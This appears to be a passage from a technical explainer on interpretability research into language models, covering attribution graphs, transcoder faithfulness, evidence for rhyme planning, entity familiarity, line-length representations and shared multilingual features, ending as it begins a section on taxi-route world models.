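A planned rhyme is not strictly a world representation, since it corresponds to text the model has yet to write, not to anything outside the text. But it shows that an internal state can stand for something absent from the input and shape many words of output. It does not show that the model compares possible futures. Features for two candidate words are active at once, but the graph contains no trial lines leading to either word and no step that chooses the better line. The "rabbit" features are also the ordinary features for the word, which are active when the model reads about rabbits.

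### Do smaller models plan?

The rhyme result comes from one proprietary model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models, and set two conditions for it. The model needs an internal representation that

1. causes it to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later (forward planning), and
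2. causes it to produce a context that suits that word (backward planning).

They illustrate the second condition with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and this later causes it to write "Austin", it meets the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because the model would have written "is" anyway, so the representation did nothing to prepare for "Austin".

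A simple test of both conditions is the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In its graph for the accountant sentence, "accountant" features activate features for saying "an".

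Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero where the model had succeeded, which made "an" less likely. Where the model had failed, they set the features to five times their normal strength, which made "an" much more likely. Amplifying random features did not help. Neither edit made much difference where the right answer was "a". The planned word seems to matter mainly for overcoming the model's bias toward "a", the more common article.

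The "accountant" features influence the output mostly through the features for saying "a" or "an", rather than by pushing it towards "an" directly. When the researchers repeated the edits with all other features frozen, the effects became much weaker. They also think the model is unlikely to be treating "an accountant" as one long word, because they found similar planning before "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb.

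For couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs show little planning at the start of the second line, even though the model rhymed about 60% of the time. Features that mark the approaching end of the line cause attention heads to attend to the first line's last word and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features on that word with those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition.

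To test the second, they took the lines the model had written with and without the edit and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete both lines. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case, so the words changed by the edit did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words. Some graphs contained a shorter kind of plan, such as a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

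If an edit is made too close to the last word of a line, its effect on that word can be mistaken for evidence of a plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the test of editing one position at a time on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, only one position had an effect, but here it was the last token before the rhyming word, or in one case the token before that, where an edit can directly influence the output. Edits at the newline did not change the rhyme. When the models wrote the whole line themselves, the injected word became the line's first word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

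These edits used features that directly promote a rhyming word, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin also replaced the entire residual stream at the newline with that from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that these small models do not store a rhyme at the newline, but it is only weak evidence about Haiku. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on how far the original finding generalizes.

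Models of similar size can also differ. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is active on the newline after the first line, and editing the model there can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, is not active on the newline in the same way, and editing Llama there does not change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines a position's representation as "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. The position is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the activations there redirects the rhyme. Haiku's newline passed a test of the second kind, but that is no reason to assume that language models in general plan their rhymes.

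### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Haiku can also represent something about its own knowledge. When asked in conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When given the same question as an unfinished sentence, outside the conversation format, it answers "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know what stops it from guessing in conversation.

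In the graph, features that are active in any conversation with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. Features for unknown names activate this group further. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for Jordan, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

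When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most of the edits had to be very strong, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

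The same mechanism can let a false answer through. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but no "known answer" features were active for Batson. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline to answer.

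The label "known answer" therefore overstates what these features represent. In these examples, they respond to whether a name is familiar, and the model answers or declines based on them. Familiarity is a useful guide because a model that has learned to recognise a name has usually learned something about the person. It fails when the model has learned the person's field but not the fact in question. The graph may then describe the model correctly even though the model relies on the wrong quantity.

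The researchers say Haiku may only be making a plausible guess, based on the name, about whether it knows the answer, so the case doesn't show that Haiku checks its memory for the answer. The case also doesn't explain invented facts in general, because a model could make other kinds of mistake when no name is involved.

### The length of a line as a position on a curve

Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. This is harder because the model receives tokens, not characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku does it.

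In one of their examples, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the word and the space before it take up 4 characters. If it is "aluminum", they take up 9, so the model should start a new line. For a line width k, a current count c and a next word of length w (including the space), the rule is to break the line if

w > k − c

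In the graph for the "aluminum" example, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the planned next word to predict the line break.

The position features cover overlapping ranges. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The researchers found ten such features, whose ranges are wider at higher counts. Two or three neighbouring features are active at any count, so the researchers suspected that the features were pieces of a single continuous representation. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve in order of count.

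A circle illustrates why a curve is useful. Suppose the model represents a count c by the point (cos θc, sin θc), and a width k by the point at the angle θk. An attention head can rotate the first point by a fixed angle θd before it takes the dot product with the second. The result is

cos(θ(k − c − d))

which is largest when k − c = d, that is, when exactly d characters remain. (This works as long as the counts do not go all the way round the circle.) A head of this kind detects one particular distance from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads in Haiku that do something similar with different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate. The model then represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This allows a linear boundary to separate the words that fit from those that don't.

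A linear probe would have given the wrong idea of this representation. After the first layer, one predicted the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the counts do not lie along a straight line. The researchers had begun with probes and interventions but made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, and the graph showed them which quantities to look for.

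They tested the curve with two interventions. Removing its subspace made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with others, using

a′ = a − μ_c + μ_c′

where a is an activation vector and μ_c is the average activation at count c. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change where the model broke the line.

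So the model represents roughly how far along the line it is and uses this to decide when to start a new one. Probes trained to read the count after the first layer had a typical error of about 5 characters, and the researchers could disrupt the count with certain sequences of characters. The representation may also not extend to unfamiliar lengths. In another experiment, reported in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix fit the same kind of representation with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 when the range went up to 300. The longer counts may follow a curve of a different shape, so the poor fit doesn't prove that the model would fail on long lines, but it is a reason to test it on them.

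This is a modest example of a learned world model, as defined earlier. A character count is a sum of token lengths, which a linear function could compute from the input, though having to restart the sum at every line break makes the task harder. These experiments give no evidence that Haiku represents a two-dimensional page.

### Concepts shared across languages

A feature that responds to "small" might represent a size or just an English word. Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs contain features for antonyms and for smallness that do not depend on the language, and separate features that represent which language to answer in.

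The researchers could change each part independently. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each of the three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym edit needed about four times the normal strength to take effect, and this threshold was similar in all three languages.

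The circuits are less alike than they look in a simplified diagram. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. English is also something of a default, since the shared features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to English words. The graph also omits a crucial step, because the antonym features seem to lead from "small" to "large" by changing where attention heads attend, which an attribution graph treats as fixed.

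One explanation for shared features is that models translate everything into English, the language of most of their training text. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each transcoder feature f, they computed the share p_l of its activity that occurred in each language l, and then the entropy

H(f) = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

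which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The same pattern appeared whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and in a model trained only on the other four languages, so shared features can form without English. They may need more than four layers, since the pattern was missing in the four-layer models.

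Features shared across languages make it less likely that the model has only learned how one language uses the word "small", but they do not show that it represents the size of objects. Translations of a word tend to occur in similar contexts, so the structure of text could explain this result, as it could for colours and capitals. A better test would have the model compare particular objects whose relative sizes people rarely mention.

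### Tracing a concept instead of a word

In all these cases, the researcher starts from a word the model produces and traces it back. This can miss a representation that has no immediate effect on the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model might correctly predict that the platform "removed" the message, but a graph for that word need not show how the model recognised the message as toxic.

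Concept-targeted attribution traces the score of a linear probe instead of the input to a target feature. Both are dot products with the residual stream, if the feature's input is taken before its threshold, so the calculation is nearly the same, with the probe's direction replacing the feature's encoder vector. The graph shows which earlier features raised or lowered the probe's score on a given prompt.

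Palit and colleagues did this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt they built one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Prompts with a new next token | Truthfulness score | Prompts with a new next token |
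|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, one set of features builds up the probe's score and a different set determines the next token. The separation is less clear for truthfulness, where most of the score depends on features that appear in both the probe's graph and the next token's graph. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

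Part of the separation follows from how the researchers selected the features. A feature with a large influence on the next token would normally appear in the token's graph, which would exclude it from the group that appears only in the probe's graph. So the finding that removing this group left the token unchanged is not very surprising.

In Gemma, statistics describing a graph's shape, such as how much of the influence passes through a few nodes, also predicted how accurate the probe was at a given layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More accurate probes tended to have graphs with a few dominant features, especially for toxicity. This could help researchers tell whether a probe reads something the model computes in a few clear steps or a loose combination of many small signals.

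But a graph that ends at a probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The features that appear only in the toxicity graph raise the probe's score without changing the next token, so that token gives no reason yet to count them as a world representation. They might still affect later text, for example if the model goes on to explain why the platform removed the message. A researcher could test this by removing these features and letting the model write several more sentences.

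## Checking that the graph describes the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is not guaranteed to work the same way as the original model. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement reaches its output by the same steps as the original. The best-known figures about attribution graphs do not measure mechanistic faithfulness.

### What the headline figures measure

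The best replacement for the 18-layer model, running without error terms, matches the original's top token on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts at random from pretraining-style text, but kept only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowers the match rate, though excluding the original's mistakes may raise it. The match rate is useful for comparing transcoders, but it doesn't measure how often an attribution graph is right, because a replacement model can produce the same token as the original through a different mechanism, or use the same mechanism and produce a different token because of small errors in the last layers.

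Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, though they say the share is difficult to quantify. A satisfying graph can still be wrong. They fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of their edits, so they could not relabel a feature to suit the result. This makes each case more credible, but they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".

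The simplified diagrams in these papers omit much of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output their diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out routine features, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. A diagram may therefore show the most interesting step but omit others needed to produce the answer.

### What error nodes can and cannot reveal

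The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt's tokens.

The completeness and replacement scores can differ a lot because losses compound along a path. If every node gets a fraction c of its input from features and tokens, and the rest from errors, about cⁿ of the influence remains after n steps. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one prompt from a patent document, "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". The cross-layer graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer graph has 0.78 and 0.37. Since 0.80² is 0.64 and 0.78⁴ is 0.37, we would expect roughly these replacement scores if paths had two steps in the cross-layer graph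 and four in the per-layer graph. The per-layer graph's lower replacement score may therefore reflect longer paths rather than a worse explanation of each step.

In some graphs, error nodes hide the steps that researchers want to trace. Haiku refused a request to write a macro that searches for passwords, although the user had scrambled the spelling and capitals. The graph shows refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it doesn't show what activated those features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on.

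A researcher should not make claims about a position where error nodes supply most of the input. Small errors don't guarantee that the graph is faithful to the model, because error nodes measure only what the transcoder fails to reproduce. A transcoder could reproduce a layer's output perfectly by a different method than the layer uses, and the error would be zero.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

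The local replacement model includes error terms that guarantee it matches the original model on the prompt it was built for. Even without them, agreement on one input would be weak evidence that the two models work the same way. For example, a network that adds and one that multiplies both output 4 when given 2 and 2, and we can only tell them apart by changing an input.

Agreement on many inputs is better evidence, but not proof. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by very different steps. Two sorting programs whose memory also matched after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. Transcoders face a similar constraint because they have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not only the final prediction. This limits how much their computation can differ from the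 model's, but a transcoder can still use a different method within a layer. A cross-layer transcoder can also differ across layers, since a feature in an early layer can supply part of a later layer's output.

### Which edits are real tests

Researchers test a graph by editing features in the original model, but the editing method guarantees some of the results. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use "constrained patching". They change a feature's activation, calculate what this would do to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs at those values. Later layers then run normally, except that the attention weights stay frozen.

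They avoid the simpler method of adding the feature's decoder vectors at each layer as the model runs, because it could count the same effect twice. If the original model's activity in layer 2 causes its activity in layer 3, an edit at layer 2 already changes layer 3, and a second edit there would add the same change again.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature is in layer 2, a "Texas" feature in layer 5 and a "say Austin" feature in layer 12 (the layer numbers are invented). If a researcher suppresses "Dallas" over layers 2 to 5, the edit removes the vectors that the "Texas" feature reads, so "Texas" becomes weaker, as the graph predicts. The edit guarantees this result, so the researcher learns almost nothing from it. Checking whether "say Austin" also becomes weaker is a real test, because the original model's MLPs in layers 6 to 11 have to pass the effect on. If the researcher extended the range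 to layer 12, only the direct route from "Dallas" could affect "say Austin", so the experiment would no longer test the route through "Texas".

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an effect beyond the edited range can differ from the prediction because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect, or because the original model lacks the indirect route. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because these are easy to interpret and don't suffer from the same artefacts. So in their Dallas experiments, the new answers are more important evidence than the weakened Texas features.

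The choice of range also gives researchers some room to find what they expect. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end points for each group of features and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. Their edits also freeze the attention weights, as the graph does, so a successful edit doesn't show that the feature would have the same effect if attention could respond to the change.

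Many edits must be strong to have any effect. Setting the acronym's "say _A" feature to −1 times its normal activation barely changed the output, but setting it to −5 times did change it. The "say _A" group contains only this feature, whereas the corresponding group for "D" contains six. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they often need strong edits because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but strong edits, like the earlier probe edits, need to be compared with equally strong random edits.

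Edits are most informative when they test a precise prediction, based on the graph, that could easily fail. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The two experiments support separate paths for size and last digit, but not the idea that the model simply uses the remaining digit twice.

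### How well graphs predict edits overall

To test more than hand-picked cases, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. They compared these effects with the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order. Influence is a fairly good guide to which features affect each other. But the comparison ignores signs, so it can't show whether a feature that should strengthen another actually weakens it. Each edit also covered three layers, and some of the agreement may come from direct effects that the edit guarantees.

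In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change in both models and compared the effects on their activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with this cosine similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the difference in direction alone could account for the disagreement.

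The disagreement grows in later layers, where the directions diverge gradually but the sizes can become very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation causes the problem with size, because it prevents the local replacement model from rescaling its activity after an edit as the original model can. Larger transcoders reproduce the original's activations more accurately, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

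The edits in the case studies could succeed despite these results because they are a less demanding test of the graph. To confirm that a group of features pushes the model towards "Austin", a researcher needs only the direction of one large effect, which is much easier to predict than every activation ten layers later. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level, with a lot of room for improvement in the details.

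### A transcoder that memorises

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real language model in enough detail to say exactly where a graph is wrong, so researchers have built small networks whose mechanisms they know and trained transcoders on them.

Olah used a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. It needs only two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the two-neuron solution almost exactly.

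Olah then added one example that appeared again and again, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

where λ and b are constants. This feature responds specifically to p and outputs p. The original network gives p no special treatment, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original did not. It benefits because the true method needs three active features for p, while the memorised one needs a single feature. The output stays correct and the sparsity penalty falls.

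Changing one input shows the difference. With λ = 1 and b = 2, chosen for illustration, the dot product p · x is 3 when the input is p, so the memorising feature has an activation of 1 and gives the correct output. If we lower the first input from 1 to 0.5, the original's first three outputs become (0.5, 1, 1), because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's activation falls to 0.5, so it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph built on this feature would falsely show the first input contributing to all three outputs.

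The memorising feature appears only when there is both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and more of either makes it more likely. Both conditions probably hold for transcoders trained on language models, since web text contains many copies of licences, prayers and famous speeches. If a graph includes a feature for one exact passage, the passage may be stored in the model or only in the transcoder. Changing one word of the passage and comparing how the model and the transcoder respond could help show which.

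Olah also tried a remedy, which penalises the transcoder when it responds differently from the original to small changes in the input. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, the penalty is

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the toy network, this removed the memorising feature, although some other features were still slightly wrong. The method may not work as well in real models. If a layer stores features in superposition, its derivatives include side effects of the overlap, which a transcoder should not copy. A transcoder could also match the derivatives by using steep features that are barely active and so add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

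### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in a way that matters more for claims about reasoning. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the network has two MLP layers. The first computes

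e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If a is false and b is true, f is 1. So e + f is 1 when the first XOR is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for the second. The output i is 1 only when both XORs are true. The network needs the intermediate results to compute i because they are the second layer's only inputs.

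Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second-layer features read the intermediate results, as the real second layer does. When the pressure for sparsity was high enough, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers directly.

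One such feature could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input where this feature is 1 and erases e between the two layers. In the original network, the sum of the intermediate results falls from 2 to 1, so i changes from 1 to 0. The lookup feature doesn't depend on e, so it still outputs 1. The transcoder matches the original network's output on every possible input but mispredicts the effect of erasing e.

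The sparsity penalty from the earlier section explains why training favours the lookup table. Each feature adds tanh(c‖d‖a) to the penalty, where a is its activation, c is a constant and d joins all its decoder vectors into one long vector. If c and a are 1 and each decoder vector has length 1, a feature that writes to one layer adds tanh(1) = 0.76. If it writes to two layers, the joined vector has length √2, and the feature adds tanh(√2) = 0.89. A second feature in the later layer would add another 0.76. An active feature can therefore write the next layer's output with only a small increase in the penalty, so a transcoder can lower its total penalty by skipping a step.

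A lookup table needs more features as the task grows, which limits how large a task this shortcut can handle. For ten XORs joined by AND, the network would need 21 neurons, while the table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. But the penalty depends on how many features are active on each input, not on how many the transcoder contains. Each input would activate at most one of those 1,024 entries, and the largest transcoders have millions of features. A transcoder could therefore hold a table of this size, though not one covering everything a language model does.

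Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length of each decoder vector separately and adding the lengths, which would increase the penalty for writing to two layers. They also suggest, as an alternative, letting each feature write only to the next few layers. They had not yet tested either change.

### The evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders skip steps in real models, they should have more active features in early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this prediction in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as the later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data had about the same number of active features in each layer.

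In a comparison of attribution graphs for dozens of prompts on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all the contribution to the output in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers. In the per-layer graphs, the contribution built up steadily across the whole model.

These results fit the theory but don't prove it. Cross-layer transcoders are supposed to replace a long chain of similar features with a single early one, so we would expect more of the computation to happen in early layers even in a faithful transcoder. We can't tell from this pattern alone whether the transcoder replaced a chain that only repeats "Copenhagen" or one that turns "Dallas" into "Texas".

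In a more detailed case, Gemma correctly continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT licence, a standard software licence, with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. Together they produce the answer, which suggests that general knowledge of grammar helps the model recall a memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group in the cross-layer graph. Its features connect mostly to features for individual tokens, which suggests pure memorisation.

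The verb features seem to have a role in Gemma. They were active in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence the model could not have memorised. This supports the per-layer account, but the edits show only that these features can change the form of the verb. They don't establish that the model normally needs the features to recite the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be right here and that the per-layer transcoder may have added a step.

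The two graphs lead to different predictions about what the model will do after a researcher edits it or gives it new text, so in those cases it matters which account is right. It may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's ordinary outputs.

### Reading a missing step or a direct route

A missing intermediate step in a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model has no such step. The transcoder may have skipped it, or it may lie in an error node or in the computation that determines where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that finding no problem in a safety audit with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because they might have missed the problem.

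An intermediate step that does appear in the graph, such as the Texas features in Haiku's, is more credible because the sparsity penalty favours leaving such steps out. But a feature's presence doesn't prove that the original model uses it, as the memorising feature in the toy network shows. Proving that requires editing the original model, as in the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" deserves more caution. Lindsey and colleagues interpret it as shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route. This may be correct, but a transcoder that had partly skipped the Texas step would produce the same kind of edge. To test the direct route, a researcher could suppress "Dallas" in the original model while holding the Texas features at their normal strength. If "Austin" still became less likely, that would be evidence of a route that bypasses the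 known Texas features, though the transcoder might have missed other features for Texas.

A graph may also show fewer steps than the model takes. In the per-layer Copenhagen graph described earlier, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may occur in the original model.

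Building both graphs is a useful check, but the per-layer graph can't be assumed correct. Olah's memorising feature appeared in a transcoder for a single layer, so per-layer transcoders can fail in that way too. When Ameisen and colleagues compared both kinds with the original model, the direction of their responses to edits matched the original's about equally well. Both kinds are also trained to be sparse, so they might have the same errors. A more independent check would avoid trained features.

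### Tracing the model's own neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through MLP neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label in general, but a neuron can still have a clear role on one prompt. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the original model.

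They tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked the neurons by their contribution, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs, the circuit's score is

(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

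where "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron fixed and 4.6 with only the circuit running. The score is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and letting the other neurons run, which should give a score near 0. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons give circuits as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. They attribute earlier, less favourable results for neurons partly to the fact that researchers had often measured the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but they dropped neurons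 whose activation fell below a threshold. Arora and colleagues call this test unfair because it did not trace all the neurons by their contributions.

They then repeated the Dallas case in the chat version of the same Llama model. The algorithm found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups like those in Haiku, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the strength of each group altered the model's top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

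This is good evidence that the two-step pattern is not just a product of cross-layer transcoders. It is weaker evidence about Haiku, which is a different model. The researchers also knew which groups they were looking for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and they picked a suitable strength for each edit. Their tracing method treats attention weights as fixed, a limitation it shares with attribution graphs.

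### Testing on a known mechanism

Another check is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that work together to promote two-digit endings above the starting year and suppress those below it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a cross-layer transcoder to study the same model. The researchers built a graph for the sentence about 1711, selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely outputs, and varied the starting year. Many of these features are relevant, including several that respond just before the larger number in a pair or list, in texts ranging from dates to prices.

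But the features compare years less neatly than the neurons found in 2023. One highly ranked feature promotes endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year ends in a number from 6 to 14, and a third only when it ends in 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire compares the narrowest features to special-case lookups. The 2023 neurons respond across a much wider range of years.

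The features may be narrow because sparsity rewards lookup tables, but a simpler explanation is that Goodfire selected them from one prompt with the year 1711, which would favor features that respond only to years near 11. Other prompts might reveal similar features for other ranges, which together make a general comparison. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation, although the features may correct one another when they are active together. The experiment shows that a graph can find the part of a model that does a computation without correctly describing the form of that computation.

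A researcher should also vary the prompt. Someone who studies how a model compares years using only a graph for 1711 can mistake a feature that represents "11" for one that represents "greater than". Paraphrasing the prompt helps for the same reason. Narrow features can differ between prompts that share a mechanism, so comparing the roles of groups of features, and the effects of editing them, is better than counting the features two graphs share.

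### A short checklist

Before accepting a claim based on an attribution graph, it is worth working through these points:

1. Find out how the researchers chose the prompt and how many others they tried.
2. Check how much of the input comes from error nodes at the positions the claim is about, and whether the explanation depends on where the model attends.
3. Ignore effects that the edit guarantees. Look for changes beyond the edited layers, especially in the output.
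4. Ask which strengths and layer ranges the researchers tried, and whether equally strong edits to random features had the same effect.
5. If the claim is about a missing step or the number of steps, compare the graph with one built from per-layer transcoders or neurons.
6. If the claim is about a direct route, edit its starting point while holding the suspected intermediate step fixed.
7. Repeat the edits on paraphrases and new examples. If possible, also use a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point.

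## Testing whether a learned map is coherent

Even if researchers correctly find that a model tracks a taxi's position, its map could include streets that don't exist or treat one junction as two. To check, they have to compare the map with the city. Two research groups studied the same transformer, trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, and came to very different conclusions about its map, which shows how hard this comparison is.

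### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a street map with 4,580 junctions. They wrote each taxi route as a short sequence of tokens for the origin, the destination, the moves (such as "N", "NE" or "W") and the end of the route, in that order. The sequence doesn't name the junctions along the way, so a model has to infer the taxi's position from the moves.

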